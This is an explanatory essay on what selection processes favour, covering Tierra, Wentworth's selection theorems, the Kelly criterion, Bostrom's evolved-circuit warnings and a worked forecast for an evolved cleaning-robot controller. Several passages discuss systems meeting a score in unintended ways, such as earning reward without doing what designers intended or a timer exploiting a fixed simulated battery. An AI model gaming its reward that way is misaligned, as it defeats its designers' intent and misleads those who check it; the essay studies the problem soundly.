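In 1990 Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs shared a computer's memory. He expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites, short programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's. Other programs became immune to them, and later programs took processing time from the parasites. Ray had not planned any of this, but a biologist who knew that programs could run each other's code might well have forecast some form of parasitism, because parasites are common in nature and a shorter program takes less time to copy.

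Outcomes that resemble biology surprise the programmer, but they also follow a pattern, because similar outcomes evolved in very different materials. This suggests that a programmer can sometimes predict the general kind of outcome without being able to predict its form.

### Theorems about what selection favours

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposes looking for such regularities mathematically. A *selection theorem* is a result about what kind of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of an AI system or competition between firms. Wentworth wants to know, for example, what form an agent's goals take and how it represents the world.

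One of his existing examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule about betting. Suppose that traders repeatedly bet a fixed fraction f of their money at even odds and win 60 per cent of the time. Their average growth per bet, on a logarithmic scale, is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

A trader's money grows fastest in the long run when f, the fraction she bets each time, is 0.2. At that fraction she gains about 2 per cent per bet, while a trader who always bets half her money loses about 3 per cent. After enough bets, traders who bet about 20 per cent will hold nearly all the money.

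That is a firm prediction about behaviour, and it requires no simulation. It doesn't specify the mechanism, since one successful trader may calculate the best fraction and another may bet it out of habit. It also assumes that some traders bet about 20 per cent to begin with. Many selection theorems likewise prove that one design beats the alternatives, but not that a search will ever produce it. Work on which designs appear first, including work on simplicity bias, addresses this gap.

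Wentworth acknowledges that the existing theorems have gaps and that their assumptions do not quite fit real agents. A theorem about structure also has to specify the environments to which it applies. *Understanding Selection Theorems* points out that storing the world as an array of pixels works well for an agent that plays Pac-Man, because the screen contains everything it needs, but is a poor choice in some other settings.

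The most relevant theorem for evolved designs would establish whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Altair (2024) was still trying to state such a theorem precisely in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Nolfi's wall-and-cylinder robot suggests that the answer is not always yes, because it behaved as if it recognised cylinders but had no component for recognising them. A huge table that listed a response to every possible history of sensor readings could also behave like an agent without any separate goals or plans. A theorem would need conditions that exclude such cases, perhaps by limiting the system's size or requiring it to cope with a wide range of environments.

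### Evolved circuits as a warning about powerful search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a different lesson in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he used Thompson's tone circuit and Layzell's radio as warnings about powerful search. He was discussing a proposal to build very capable AI as a tool. The tool would search for a good plan and display it, as a map program displays a route, and people would decide whether to follow it. Bostrom was concerned that a strong enough search might find a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody expected or wanted.

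How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes the radio as a passing reference in the book, but a particularly useful case for explaining the issues to people outside AI. The radio illustrates the concern well, because the score rewarded an oscillating signal and the search found a design whose signal came from nearby computers. Thompson's circuit is weaker support because it did exactly what he wanted, although its unfamiliar mechanism is a problem for anyone who has to maintain it or move it to another chip.

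Neither circuit did any harm, and in both cases people found out what was going on by testing. The examples support the premise that a search can meet a criterion in ways nobody foresaw. Whether that would be dangerous depends on what the resulting system can do and on who checks it before anyone relies on it.

A more powerful search can make the problem worse when the score is faulty. In the earlier example of 100 equally good controllers, the simulator overrated the winner by about 12.5 points on average. With 10,000 such controllers, the figure would rise to about 19, because a larger field contains more extreme errors. A stronger search may also find designs that are really better, and which effect is larger depends on how closely the score reflects performance on the job.

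The forum post *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, which starts from Bostrom's two circuits, predicts that designs of this kind will slowly make a large part of technology incomprehensible to people. That is far from certain, because buyers can insist on designs they understand. Google preferred its evolved scheduling rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read the rule.

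What small evolved systems imply about large trained ones, such as language models, is less clear. Lehman and colleagues connect faulty fitness functions with a recognised problem in AI safety, that a system may earn its reward without doing what its designers intended. The logic applies to both kinds of system, because selecting only by score cannot separate two designs with the same score, but the frequencies seen in evolved systems do not carry over to trained ones. Developers train large networks by gradient descent, which in the skull experiment produced a very different internal organisation from the one people had bred. Language models also learn from human writing, which no random genotype contains.

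Replication is another obstacle. Lenski's team could run 50 populations and count how many evolved EQU. A developer may be able to afford to train a large model only once, and by the calculation used for EQU, a feature missing from a single run could still occur in up to 95 per cent of runs. Lehman and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that researchers could use digital evolution to develop their intuitions about incentives. It costs little enough for them to make many forecasts and see how often they are wrong.

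### A forecast for an imagined robot

Suppose a company wants to evolve a controller for a cleaning robot, which must avoid furniture and return to its charger before the battery runs out. The controller is a network with ten units between the robot's sensors and motors. The engineers expect some units to steer the robot around obstacles, others to steer it towards a light on the charger, and one to switch it between cleaning and returning based on the battery level.

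Before the search begins, they write down forecasts that a test can settle, with a probability for each:

- At least 15 of 20 runs will produce a controller that gets back to the charger in 90 per cent of new rooms (80 per cent likely).
- More than half of the working controllers will have a battery switch. Fixing one unit's output will stop the robot returning but leave it able to avoid obstacles, and with that unit working, the robot will turn back sooner if the battery drains faster (60 per cent likely).
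- In most of those, the robot will turn back when the battery is between 25 and 30 per cent full (20 per cent likely).

They then run the search 20 times with different random numbers. They keep the best controller from the last generation of each run, because choosing the most interesting controllers afterwards would bias the count. They test all 20 in rooms that the search never used.

Next they disable parts. In each working controller, they hold one unit at its average output, measure what the robot can still do, and repeat this for the other nine. Because of the problem with spare parts that Lenski's team met, they also disable units in pairs, which takes another 45 tests. One controller might give results like these:

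| Units held constant | Obstacles avoided | Successful returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| Unit 3 | 95% | 8% |
| Unit 7 | 41% | 39% |
| Unit 5 | 95% | 93% |
| Unit 9 | 94% | 93% |
| Units 5 and 9 | 30% | 92% |

Unit 3 fits the engineers' idea of a switch, at least by this test, but unit 7 contributes to both jobs. Units 5 and 9 look useless unless both are disabled, because each can replace the other when the robot avoids obstacles.

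Varying the conditions can reveal a mechanism that this test misses. Suppose the simulated battery always lasted ten minutes. A network with memory could then ignore the battery reading and turn back after eight minutes. The unit that kept time would look like a switch in the table above. If the engineers fit an old battery that lasts seven minutes, a robot with a timer runs out of power before it turns back, while one that reads the battery reaches the charger. They would also change the lighting, the floor surface and the position of the charger.

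Finally, they report how often each design evolved, including the failures.

| Design | Runs out of 20 | Plausible long-run rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery switch, as expected | 9 | 26–66% |
| Shared units with no separate switch | 6 | 15–52% |
| Timer | 3 | 5–36% |
| No working controller | 2 | 3–30% |

The forecast of performance was right if all 18 working controllers reached the 90 per cent mark. The forecast about the switch was narrowly wrong, because nine of 18 is not more than half. The three timers do not count, because they turn back at the same time however fast the battery drains. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. The first forecast, if right, scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the second scores (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. Lower is better, and answering "50 per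 cent" every time would score 0.25. Two forecasts are too few to judge anyone, but a record of 50 would show whether the engineers can predict structure better than chance.

The wide intervals show how little 20 runs can establish about any one design, which matters most for designs that never appeared. If none of the 20 controllers drives over the charger's cable, the rate of that fault could still be about 14 per cent, because a fault that common would be absent from all 20 runs with a probability of (1 − 0.14)^20, or roughly 5 per cent. Lowering this upper limit to 1 per cent would take 299 runs without the fault. These figures assume that the encoding, the score and the tests stay the same. If any of them changes, the engineers need new runs, as the drop from 23 successes to none in Lenski's populations shows.

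The engineers can check more easily for a fault that somebody has already thought of by building the unwanted controller by hand and scoring it. If a timer earns full marks, the fitness function does not penalize timers, and the engineers can vary the simulated battery before the first run.
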